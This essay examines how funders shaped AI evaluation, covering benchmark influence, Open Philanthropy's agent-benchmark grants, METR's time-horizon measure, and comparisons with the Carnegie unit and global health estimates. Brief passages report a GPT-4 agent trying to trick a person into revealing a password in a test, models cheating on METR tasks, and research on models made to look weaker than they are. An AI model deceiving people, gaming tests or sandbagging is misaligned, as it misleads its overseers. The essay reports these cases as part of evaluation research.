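A benchmark with 999 citations and 9,999 stars scores 6.9 + 2.3 = 9.2 with natural logarithms, while one with 99 citations and no stars scores 4.6. The first counts only twice as much despite having ten times the citations. An institution therefore rises in this ranking mainly by contributing to many benchmarks rather than to a single famous one.

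Even on this scale, influence is very uneven, with the top institution of 424 holding about 31% of the total and the next two holding 9.4% and 8.3%. In a related network of benchmarks, authors and institutions, Google, Microsoft and Stanford University have the most connections. Model development is less concentrated. In a separate dataset, the most prolific developer released about 17% of the models.

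Cebrian and colleagues summarise the inequality with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means every institution has the same amount and a value close to 1 means one institution has nearly everything. But their figures are not fully consistent. They report almost the same Gini, 0.889, for benchmark output by country, and a table of robustness checks starts from 0.675. They also report a concentration index equivalent to 420 on the 10,000-point scale, which is impossible if the top institution holds 31%, because that share alone contributes 31², or 961. The top shares they report imply an index between about 1,100 and 1,550.

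Comparing the Gini coefficient with the funding index would be misleading. The eight funders with a positive figure for 2025 have a Gini of only 0.71, which makes money look more evenly spread than influence, because the influence data include over 300 institutions with less than 0.1% each, while the funding table leaves out tiny donors. Shares at the top are easier to compare, and by that measure money looks considerably more concentrated than influence. The three largest funders supplied 89% of the money in 2025, while the three leading institutions held 49% of benchmark influence.

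The two kinds of concentration also involve different organisations. Google and Microsoft can pay for their own benchmarks, and neither appears in Manifund's table. This counts against the idea that philanthropic money determined which tests became influential, but it is not a fair test of that idea. The requirement for open data excludes benchmarks with secret questions, and tests for dangerous abilities often need to keep their questions secret. Only 13 of the 134 benchmarks deal specifically with fairness or bias, and only 4 with toxicity. University authors may also have had grants, which a count of employers does not record.

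Citations are also an imperfect sign of use. Only three of the study's 20 most influential benchmarks are among the core tests in HELM, Stanford's broad evaluation suite. For many benchmarks, Cebrian and colleagues had to use a language model to infer where the authors worked. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helped pay for the study, although the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

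### Why new benchmarks might spread influence

Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation to explore what keeps influence concentrated. It resembles the urn models of lock-in. At each step, a new evaluator either creates a benchmark, with a small fixed probability, or picks an existing one. The simulation weights each existing benchmark by its past use to the power 1.5, so a benchmark with four times the past use is eight times as attractive. But each use adds to a debt that makes the benchmark less attractive, because people suspect that developers have tuned their models to it. The debt shrinks while evaluators use other benchmarks.

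If nobody creates new benchmarks, one of the old ones comes to dominate, however strongly evaluators dislike overused tests. If new benchmarks appear even occasionally, the index falls below 2,000. Increasing the penalty for overuse makes little difference.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Concentration collapses when new benchmarks are created at a rate of about 1 in 10,000 steps. Each run lasts 10,000 steps, so only one new benchmark appears on average, but an index below 2,000 requires at least six benchmarks in use. The result must therefore depend heavily on the number of benchmarks at the start.

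Real data do not clearly confirm it either. The number of new benchmarks surged in 2023 and stayed high. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that concentration fell by roughly 14% a year, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no change.

The simulation suggests that a foundation that pays for many new benchmarks could make influence less concentrated, even if it supplies all the money, because it increases the rate at which benchmarks are created. Open Philanthropy's call for benchmark proposals might have had this effect. The call would also have strengthened benchmarking as a method, so a funder could spread influence among benchmarks while narrowing the choice of evaluation methods.

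### What a large share cannot prove

If one funder paid for a random 72% of new evaluation methods, and its money had no effect on which of them succeeded, about 72% of the successful methods would still be ones it had funded. We should therefore expect a funder that large to be behind most standard methods because of its size alone. It would be more informative to compare the success rate of methods it funded with that of methods it turned down or never considered. Even if the funded methods succeeded more often, the reason could be that the funder's staff were good at spotting promising work.

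It is similarly hard to tell what causes concentrated influence. Researchers may cite Google's benchmarks because they are good, because they came first, or because Google has so many researchers producing them. Adoption can also lead to funding, if an organisation attracts grants because developers already use its tests.

A single decision at Coefficient Giving, such as its $160 million grant to a new alignment research organisation in 2026, can move more money than most other funders give in a year. Its call for benchmark proposals was therefore much more significant than the same call from a small foundation would have been. But one dominant funder is not enough to create a standard, as DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s showed. The call's effect on developers depends on how many of them were already using such tests before the grants arrived.

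## Whether the money came before adoption: agent benchmarks since 2023

*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks on November 10, 2023. The call closed on July 26, 2024, after Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants. Two of the funded benchmarks, one on hacking and one on biology, were in official use within a year of their grants. But several groups had built agent benchmarks before the call, and SWE-bench, the best-known one for programming, was already public.

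### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Some experts expected agents built on language models to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Scores on existing benchmarks changed few minds on either side. Hoping to narrow this disagreement, Open Philanthropy offered grants, usually of $300,000 to $3 million, for sets of tasks in which a model pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Applicants had to try at least one agent on their tasks.

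Construct validity, or how closely a measurement tracks what it is supposed to measure, was one of the three properties that mattered most. Here the aim was to measure the effect agents would soon have on the world, so tasks from real jobs were preferable to games. An employer can learn very little from an agent's chess score, and optimists and sceptics would interpret it differently.

Some of the tasks also had to be consequential. Open Philanthropy mentioned the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's idea of telling an AI to make a million dollars, but it would accept less ambitious tasks. The hardest tasks should take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession at least a few hours.

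The last property was a continuous scale. Models' scores on several older benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, which gives little warning. Open Philanthropy suggested giving partial credit for unfinished work, or using a series of tasks that take people progressively longer.

In return, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up four conveniences: low cost, objective scoring, exact repeatability and a large number of tasks. A benchmark of ten tasks that each cost thousands of dollars to run and needed human graders could have qualified. DARPA's word error rate, by contrast, offered these conveniences. Open Philanthropy was thus trying to move the field towards tests that users would find less convenient.

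### What it left out

Open Philanthropy ruled out tests in which a model simply answers a question in text, as well as tests of a model's values, its fairness or whether it refuses harmful requests. It also ruled out projects whose main aim was to build better agents, and broader studies of AI's effects, including randomised trials and expert surveys. A proposal for an uplift study would therefore have been ineligible.

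It could have gone to a second Open Philanthropy call, for studies of real-world impact, which opened on the same day. The *Request for Proposals* listed randomised trials first among its examples, followed by opinion polls, interviews with people who deploy agents, and collections of real cases. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it was more likely to reject proposals under this call because they would vary more in how well they served its priorities. The call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants.

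The funder thus spent about twelve times as much on agent benchmarks as on all these other methods together, in the years when early money should have mattered most. This difference may not reflect a preference for benchmarks, because good proposals for trials may have been scarce. We would need the list of rejected applications to know.

### Who shaped the call

Cotra led the programme and drafted most of the text. Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote that she is married to Paul Christiano, who founded and used to run the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR started as a team. Because of this connection, METR's predecessor could not apply.

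METR's work was nevertheless one of the models for the programme. Open Philanthropy listed METR's task suite among the projects that would qualify, expected most tasks written in METR's format to be eligible, and referred applicants to METR's software and guidance. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, commented on a draft, as did Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, two Stanford professors who later led projects that won grants. Cotra has since joined METR, as she mentions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

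This is not unusual in a small field, where the people who can criticise a call are often the people who will apply. Open Philanthropy adopted an approach that METR and some future grantees already favoured, rather than choosing one alone and then paying outsiders to take it up. The call and METR's own work were therefore not two independent choices of agent tasks.

Cotra consulted more widely about whether the programme would do more harm than good, since better measurements of AI might speed up its development. She asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI. Thirty replied, and 25 were positive about the programme or leaned that way. Nearly all the published doubts concerned acceleration or false reassurance. She did not ask whether agent benchmarks were a better use of the money than alternatives such as trials with people.

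### Where the money went

Fifteen grants from the benchmark call come to $16.7 million, about two-thirds of the total. Slightly over half of that went to tests of hacking and biology. The table shows the two grants that led to official use and five others for comparison.

| Recipient and subject | Amount | Awarded | Released | First documented official use | Latest known standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
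| FutureHouse, biology research (LAB-Bench) | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | July 16, 2024 | UK and US institutes, late 2024 | In pre-release tests in October 2025 |
| Stanford, hacking (Cybench) | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | August 19, 2024 | UK and US institutes, late 2024 | In pre-release tests in October 2025 |
| New York University, cyber operations | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Three scenarios by about January 2026 | – | A fourth scenario due in January 2026 |
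| Princeton, software engineering | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | – | – | – |
| Princeton, AI research and development | $863,143 | – | – | – | – |
| Carnegie Mellon, web-based office work | $547,452 | March 2024 | – | – | – |
| Cambridge, data science | $517,693 | July 2024 | – | – | – |

A dash means that neither the grant records nor Open Philanthropy's accounts of the programme's results supply the information. It doesn't mean that the project failed or that nobody used its benchmark. The eight grants left out of the table range from $1.7 million for a test of whether models can evaluate and replicate scientific studies, in Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*, to $54,270 for a test of whether agents can make money, in Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark*. (Good Ventures is the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz fund Open Philanthropy.)

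### From grant to official use

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions, and the hardest tasks take people days. In these contests, people break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A model that submits the right flag has clearly succeeded, so a computer can do the scoring.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark about a month after the award date listed in Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Even with 27 listed authors, the team could hardly have collected 40 tasks, tested models on them and written up the results in a month, so the project must have been well advanced when the grant was made. The researchers may have expected the money, since the call had been open since November and Liang had seen a draft, but an award made so late in the project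 is poor evidence that the funding caused the work.

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench four months after its award, but it also had its own reason to build such a test. It is a nonprofit that wants to automate scientific research, and *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) presents the benchmark as a way to measure progress towards that goal. The 2,457 questions fall into eight categories and concern practical research tasks more than scientific facts. Without the grant, FutureHouse would probably still have written a benchmark, though it might have been smaller or later.

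Official use followed quickly. Open Philanthropy reports that the UK and US government institutes used both benchmarks in late 2024 to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Berger (2025) writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that, by March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were also using benchmarks from the programme to measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. In October, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called Cybench "a key fixture" of testing before release. That description comes from an appeal to other donors, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to make its record look good. The claim about the institutes is firmer because Open Philanthropy cites their published reports.

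Here a grant came first, then a benchmark, then adoption by governments and developers, as the lock-in view requires. UK AISI began building its evaluation team in the same month as the call, so these grants reached the field before one of its most important users had established its practices.

The benchmarks that users adopted give that view less support. Cybench has automatic scoring and tasks that anyone can repeat. LAB-Bench is a large set of questions, so it is closer to the tests Open Philanthropy had excluded than to a day's work in an unfamiliar environment. The funder had offered to pay for slow, costly tests with human graders, but the two benchmarks that became prominent were convenient. Its money influenced which hacking and biology tests were available, but had much less effect on what testers wanted from a test.

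Neither benchmark stayed difficult for long. In LAB-Bench's first official use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of five categories. By 2026 models were close to the maximum score on many established hacking benchmarks, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a replacement that uses real devices and networks. Irregular is a company that tests models, so it benefits from the view that older tests are no longer adequate, but its general point is hard to dispute given how much models have improved since Cybench appeared. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score near the maximum. A saturated benchmark can remain in system cards as a routine check, but it can no longer show which of two strong models is better.

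### What already existed in 2023

Agent benchmarks existed before the call. Open Philanthropy gave examples of existing work that would have qualified, including WebArena, GAIA, Mind2Web, MLAgentBench and METR's first tasks, all from 2023. WebArena's 812 tasks, such as cancelling an order or finding the café closest to a university, take place on imitation websites. Open Philanthropy complained that most of these tasks were too easy, since an agent could complete all of them and still be far from doing anyone's job.

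SWE-bench also appeared before the call closed its first round of grants, and it became far better known than anything the programme paid for. Karthik Narasimhan, who leads the Princeton group behind it, received a grant in May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. The grant was for a new software benchmark and came after SWE-bench was public, so it can't explain why researchers created SWE-bench or first adopted it. Carnegie Mellon's grant, which Good Ventures dates to March 2024, went to Graham Neubig, who co-wrote WebArena. Both grants are better explained as a result of the researcher's earlier success than as its cause.

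Backing people with a track record is sensible, but it makes a funder look more influential than it is. Suppose that experienced teams produce a widely used benchmark half the time and newcomers one time in ten, and that funding doesn't change those odds. A funder that backs only experienced teams will then succeed five times as often as one that backs only newcomers.

The dates therefore suggest that the call had a modest influence. Researchers had already begun testing agents, but the call came early enough to affect which tests were ready when governments began testing models. It also directed attention to hacking, biology and AI research. Governments would probably have chosen the same kind of test without it, since the existing examples all used the same basic format.

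### From METR's autonomy tasks to the time horizon

METR is a useful comparison because it developed its methods alongside the call but largely outside it. Its early tasks tested whether an agent could look after itself, for example by obtaining money or access to computers. In one, an agent built on GPT-4 had to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the person online and wrote a reasonable email, but the web page it made was unconvincing. METR graded such attempts as complete, partially complete or incomplete.

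Three grades cannot convey much about an attempt that involves hundreds of actions. METR's later solution was to leave partial credit aside and use many tasks of different lengths. People with relevant skills do the tasks first, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

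Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour and b = 1 succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and on 20% of those that take four hours.

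The result is a continuous scale in units a general reader can understand, which is much of what Open Philanthropy had asked for. METR published it in March 2025 with 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR had received its first large institutional grant, announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), five months earlier, well after the first autonomy tasks.

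It is not entirely clear whether the 2023 call funded any of this work. METR does not name Open Philanthropy among its donors. But Open Philanthropy lists METR's tasks, along with Cybench and LAB-Bench, as examples of benchmarks from the call that the two institutes had used, though the list may be loosely worded. Either way, METR designed its first tasks before the call existed.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the measure. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These changes made the trend since 2023 steeper, with a doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

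METR changed its software at the same time. It had run its tests since 2023 on Vivaria, which it had built, and it now moved to Inspect, a free system that the UK government's institute had built and more people used. Five models that METR tested on both systems had somewhat different horizons, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the measure. The move is evidence against the idea that shared software locks testers in, since METR should have been among the last to leave Vivaria. The benefits of a larger network may well explain METR's switch, but that network had formed around the UK institute's software, not the early nonprofit's.

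### How well the time horizon is holding up

METR's measure is now prominent enough that outsiders regularly check it, and they have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

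The human completion times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this kind of uncertainty in the calculation and also counted the attempts in which people failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

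The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. METR (2026) reported that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated by February 2026. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because there are so few tasks at the top of the range, small decisions about the analysis also affect the estimates more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

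Cheating by models has made time horizons harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if it counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

METR responded by changing what it measures. In the full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks are much longer, and some have no automatic answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none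 of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

Some of the tests METR turned to in 2026 need human judgement. Open Philanthropy had been willing to fund such tests in 2023, but its offer was not enough to make them common. They became more attractive once models could do most of the tasks that a computer can mark, which fits the view that usefulness drives the choice of method.

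METR has also worked well beyond agent tasks. METR's *Why donate?* summarises its randomised trial, which found that experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. In late 2025, METR (2025) described a growing programme of risk assessments that combine test results with information from the companies. Being early gave METR a lasting position without tying it to its first method, and it has now adopted one of the methods excluded by the benchmark call that its first tasks helped to inspire.

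### Funded and unfunded benchmarks

A benchmark could catch on without a grant from the call. SWE-bench did so before its makers received one, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Commercial testers also make their own benchmarks. One of them, Irregular, keeps the tasks in its hacking benchmark private so that models cannot learn the answers, and its *CyScenarioBench* reports that the benchmark is already used with some frontier models.

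Grants were not enough to ensure adoption, either. Only two of the fifteen, those for Cybench and LAB-Bench, led to benchmarks that Open Philanthropy names in its accounts of official use. These two grants made up about 35% of the $16.7 million. The number of successes is probably higher, since Open Philanthropy says that testers have used other tasks privately, and some of the projects were meant more to inform researchers than to screen models before release.

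Comparing grants on the same subject is more informative. Three of the grants, to Stanford, New York University and the University of Illinois, paid for hacking benchmarks, so they shared a funder, a call for proposals and a topic. New York University's award was 71% as large as Stanford's, and Good Ventures dates it to the same month, July 2024. Stanford's group took tasks from existing competitions and released them within weeks, while the New York project had former military cyber operators write new scenarios. Around January 2026, the New York project's leader, Alex Leader, was seeking at least $2.85 million for an offensive follow-up. In that proposal, *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation*, he describes the first benchmark as defensive, with three scenarios public, and reports that it was on schedule and within budget.

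Speed and purpose might explain the difference between these two projects. Money doesn't, because both had funding from the same source. Cybench was ready first because its makers chose a design they could finish quickly. A government institute that had to test a model's hacking skills in the autumn of 2024 could therefore use Cybench but not the other project's benchmark, which did not exist yet. This early lead may then have brought Cybench more users, as in the models of increasing returns.

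None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the money from the funder's skill at picking proposals. People remember the unfunded benchmarks that did well, and including the hundreds of forgotten ones would lower the average. "Unfunded" also means only that a benchmark received no money from this call, since a university, a company or another donor always paid for it. A better test would compare the proposals that Open Philanthropy narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If the two groups had similar success, the grants made little difference. Open Philanthropy has the applications needed for this test.

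### Whether the 2025 call widened the methods

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call that funded a wider range of work than in 2023, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It covered harder benchmarks, research on the science of evaluation, and better access and tools for outside testers. Researchers could now ask for money to study how well cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, or whether a developer can make a model look weaker than it is. They could also work on ways for a developer to prove a test result without handing over the model. These projects would improve many kinds of evaluation.

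The part about benchmarks became narrower. It still accepted only tests of agents, but these now had to concern abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, attacking computer systems or undermining human oversight. The required difficulty also rose, from a few hours of an ordinary expert's time to days of work by the best in the world. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its own grantees' tests fell short of this standard. It pointed out that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and does not test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown flaws in software.

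Open Philanthropy advertised for replacements six months after Cybench came out, so it was probably not trying to entrench its first choices. But it wanted replacements in the same format. It also encouraged applicants to build their tests in Inspect, which a government institute had developed, so the largest private funder was following that institute on software, at least.

The new call was only slightly more open to trials with people than the 2023 benchmark call, which had excluded uplift studies altogether. It mentioned these studies twice, inviting proposals for standards for running them and for "policy and/or planning work" towards trials with novices, but it did not list the trials themselves among its examples.

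## Whether a funded standard can be replaced: school credits, global health estimates and AI benchmarks

Within six months of Cybench's release, Open Philanthropy was looking for harder tests. Other funded standards have lasted much longer. American schools and colleges still measure education in a unit of classroom time that a foundation began to spread in 1906, although the foundation now wants to replace it.

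### Pensions and hours of schooling

Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, wanted to give college teachers free pensions. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Carnegie Unit* recounts that his $10 million, a large sum in 1906, could not cover every college, so his foundation needed a rule for deciding which ones qualified. A college had to have at least six full-time teachers, a four-year programme and admission standards. The foundation also defined a high-school education as at least 14 units of 120 classroom hours each. A class that meets for 40 minutes five times a week reaches 120 hours in 36 weeks, about one school year.

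Only college teachers received the pensions, but high schools had a reason to follow the rule because their students needed the units to get into a qualifying college. Colleges came to measure their own courses similarly, in credit hours. According to the Carnegie Foundation's *What Is the Carnegie Unit?*, a typical three-credit course has three hours of class a week for 15 weeks. A bachelor's degree takes about 120 credits, or 1,800 class hours.

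The foundation borrowed this kind of counting from existing efforts to standardise school curricula and college entrance requirements, so the country might have settled on a common unit anyway. But the pensions gave colleges a direct reward for adopting the foundation's version. Open Philanthropy's grants for agent benchmarks paid people to build tests but left developers free to ignore them, which is a much weaker way to create a standard.

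The free pensions ended long ago, but many other arrangements now depend on the unit. More than 4,000 colleges and universities use credit hours to calculate students' financial aid, set teachers' workload and pay, and award degrees. In roughly 100,000 public schools, time determines the calendar, the testing schedule and the teachers' contracts. A college that stopped counting hours would have to find another basis for aid, workload, pay and degrees all at once, and it doesn't have the authority to change some of these rules.

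Ernest Boyer, then the foundation's president, called the unit "obsolete" in 1993 and said it was time to bury it. Two decades later the foundation began a two-year review. *The Carnegie Unit* (Silva, White and Toch, 2015) concluded that the unit was at best a crude proxy for learning, but did not recommend simply abandoning it. One reason was that the unit gives students a minimum opportunity to learn. A school that owes its students 120 hours of chemistry cannot save money by teaching 60. The other reason was that better measures would require rigorous new standards, tests and accountability systems. These would be especially hard to introduce in universities, where courses have very different aims and teachers are used to deciding for themselves.

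The first reason concerns the unit's usefulness and the second the difficulty of replacing it, so its survival fits both explanations. It is also unclear whether a better standard has lost out. New Hampshire dropped the unit and now requires students to show competence in each course. College for America, a programme at Southern New Hampshire University, has no courses or required hours, and charged $2,500 a year for as much as a student could complete. These cases show that states and colleges can drop the unit, but when the foundation described them, it admitted that big questions remained about which measures would work best, and for whom.

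If switching costs keep a standard in use, its newest users should abandon it first. College for America fits that prediction, because a new programme has no old courses to convert. New Hampshire doesn't fit it, because its public schools are as old as those in other states.

The Carnegie Foundation is now trying to replace the unit through Skills for the Future, which proposes a new "currency" based on skills that students demonstrate. With the testing organisation ETS, it has released descriptions of how students progress in collaboration, communication and critical thinking. These could form part of a new measure, but colleges could not yet use them to decide how much aid a student should get. The foundation still describes the unit as education's main currency, and the transcripts it displays from 1931 and 2020 have much the same format. It also no longer gives grants, so it cannot reward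 colleges for dropping the unit as it once rewarded them for adopting it.

### One number for death and disability

The Global Burden of Disease study, the leading measure of the world's ill health, also began with a large funder. In 1992 the World Bank wanted to compare the benefits of different health programmes for a report called *Investing in Health*. *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020) explains that until then, separate programmes at the World Health Organization (WHO) had each estimated the toll of their own diseases. They concentrated on deaths and tended to overestimate. The Bank commissioned Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of WHO to measure the toll of different diseases and injuries on one scale. Their study, published in 1993, covered more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions of the world.

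The scale they introduced is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life. In its current form, the calculation for a given year is:

DALYs = years of life lost to early deaths + (people living with a condition × its disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose that in one year two people in a small town die, each with 30 years of life expectancy left, while 500 others live with back pain that has a weight of 0.1. The deaths add 2 × 30 = 60 DALYs and the back pain adds 500 × 0.1 = 50, for a total of 110, so early death looks like the town's bigger problem.

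That ranking depends on choices that measurement can't settle. With a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the pain accounts for 75 years and comes first. It also comes first if each year of delay reduces the value of a future year by 3%, because a loss of 30 years then shrinks to about 20. Mathers (2020), in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, recounts that early editions of the study discounted future years this way and gave extra weight to the middle years of life. The study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition.

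The disability weights changed too. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) describes how a panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries, set the original weights. The 2010 edition replaced them with weights from surveys of the general public in several countries, although a later household survey in Cape Town produced significantly different values. The DALY has lasted more than thirty years partly because its producers could change its inputs without changing its name.

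### How the method changed hands

When Gro Harlem Brundtland became head of WHO in 1998, she brought Murray there, and he took the study with him. WHO soon used the burden estimates to help rank countries' health systems, which infuriated the countries near the bottom. Brundtland left in 2003. Murray went back to Harvard and began to argue that an independent body should produce health statistics, because WHO's departments were compiling the figures used to judge their own work.

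The Gates Foundation funded such a body in 2007, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, with $105 million over ten years. UW News' *With landmark 10-year investment, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation* (2026) names the state of Washington as the other founding funder. Murray has led IHME from the start. The Gates Foundation added $279 million in 2017.

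This money arrived after WHO had been publishing burden estimates for years, and WHO still had a team working on them, led by Mathers. IHME nevertheless overtook WHO within about a decade, which suggests that an established organisation is not always hard to displace. IHME's leaders were soon calling the study "arguably the de-facto source for global health accounting". People who already used DALYs could switch to IHME's figures without learning a new measure, an advantage that a rival method would have lacked.

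IHME prevailed even though its numbers were not clearly better. Its first edition estimated 1.24 million malaria deaths in 2010, while WHO estimated 655,000. For people aged five and over, IHME's estimate was more than five times WHO's. IHME also estimated 817,000 deaths among children aged 5 to 14, compared with the United Nations' 1.44 million, and later analyses of survey data came out much closer to the UN figure. In 2013 it estimated fewer than 200,000 cases of tuberculosis in children, although countries had reported about 350,000 to WHO the year before.

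WHO had been a partner in that edition. Nine of the fifteen original members of the study's core team came from outside IHME, but five outsiders left around 2011 and 2012. Mathers writes that they left because IHME would not let them see the primary data or take part in crucial decisions about method. He represented WHO on the team, so he was a party to the dispute. He also credits IHME with techniques that WHO later adopted, such as combining several statistical models into one estimate.

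WHO then started its own series, the Global Health Estimates, in 2013. WHO calculates deaths from its own and other UN sources but takes most of its disability figures from IHME, with some revisions. It could therefore replace the mortality part of the DALY calculation with its own work much more easily than the disability part.

The World Bank, which had commissioned the original study, also tried to use IHME's figures but ended up building its own index. Its president announced in 2017 that the two organisations would jointly rank countries by their investment in people's health and education. Bank staff found that too many of the estimates relied on imputation, which means filling gaps in one country's data with figures from similar countries. One of them explained, at a 2018 event that Tichenor and Sridhar describe, that ministers would not have recognised the resulting numbers as their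 own. The Bank would also have found it harder to press countries for better data, and nobody could have told whether a country's score had changed because of its policies or a new statistical model.

A UN expert group had similar objections in 2018, when it rejected WHO's wish to replace its own index of access to health care with one from IHME. The group thought member states would not accept figures so far removed from their data. So organisations that answer to governments had both a reason to refuse the dominant supplier and the means to do so.

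WHO and IHME nevertheless agreed in 2018 to work towards a single burden study, but it has not replaced WHO's own series. *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death* (Anderson, 2026) reported that WHO released new estimates on October 2, 2026, covering more than 160 diseases and injuries from 2000 to 2023.

### Monopoly or public good

Manjari Mahajan, a professor of international studies at the New School, has made the best-known complaint about IHME's position. *The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics* (Mahajan, 2019) linked the institute's rise to the relative sidelining of WHO, and she later told The Nation that IHME had "a kind of monopoly of knowledge production". By 2020, when the magazine published its investigation, the Gates Foundation had given IHME more than $600 million. Bill Gates had said he wanted everybody to see the institute as the definitive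 source of information. An official at UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told Mahajan that criticising IHME in public might put Gates money for a polio campaign at risk.

IHME replied that alternative estimates exist for nearly everything it publishes. As WHO's series shows, that is a fair answer to the literal charge of monopoly. But IHME often has no rival of similar scope for more specific figures, such as those for one district or for years lost to migraine, and an alternative estimate of total malaria deaths is little help to someone who needs them. Mahajan also used the word "dominance", which describes IHME's position better than "monopoly".

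Tichenor and Sridhar were more worried about what the 2018 agreement might lead to. The Gates Foundation pays for nearly all of the burden study and is also one of WHO's largest funders. If the two sets of estimates became one, the foundation would have a great deal of control over how the world measures the success of its own health programmes. WHO has kept publishing its estimates, which has so far prevented the full merger they feared, but the foundation still pays for the numbers it uses to choose and judge its grants.

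Many of IHME's critics think the world is better off with its estimates. Shiffman and Shawar (2020), in *Strengthening accountability of the global health metrics enterprise*, call global health metrics a public good and have used the burden study in their own research. They object that the contest over metrics is uneven. A very rich foundation, the institute it funds and *The Lancet*, the medical journal that publishes the study and gains citations from it, face mostly anthropologists and sociologists who have little money and publish in specialised journals. Shiffman and Shawar think the metrics may therefore have spread for reasons beyond their scientific merit.

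Bhutta (2025), in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, defends the study more warmly, calling it a major innovation and a public good. The study now has over 17,000 collaborators in 167 countries. But Bhutta also points to implausible results in countries with little data. For example, the estimated harm from poor child growth in Yemen and Sudan is several times lower than in neighbouring Somalia and Ethiopia, which does not match other estimates of undernutrition.

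Supplying a public good can strengthen the supplier's position. Shiffman and Shawar report the concern that health ministries in poor countries see global institutions producing estimates without local data, conclude that their own information systems are not worth paying for, and then need the estimates even more. *Global estimates of country health indicators* describes a related effect, in which a larger supply of estimates seems to create demand for more detailed and frequent ones. Both effects would give the leading producer increasing returns, though neither source measures their size.

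Users also have trouble finding out when the estimates are wrong. About 60 million people die each year, and fewer than half of them have a medical record that gives the cause. For most diseases in most poor countries, there is never a count of deaths to check the estimates against. The coronavirus pandemic was an exception, because counts of deaths were available within weeks. IHME's early projections badly underestimated the epidemic in the United States, and other research groups quickly challenged them.

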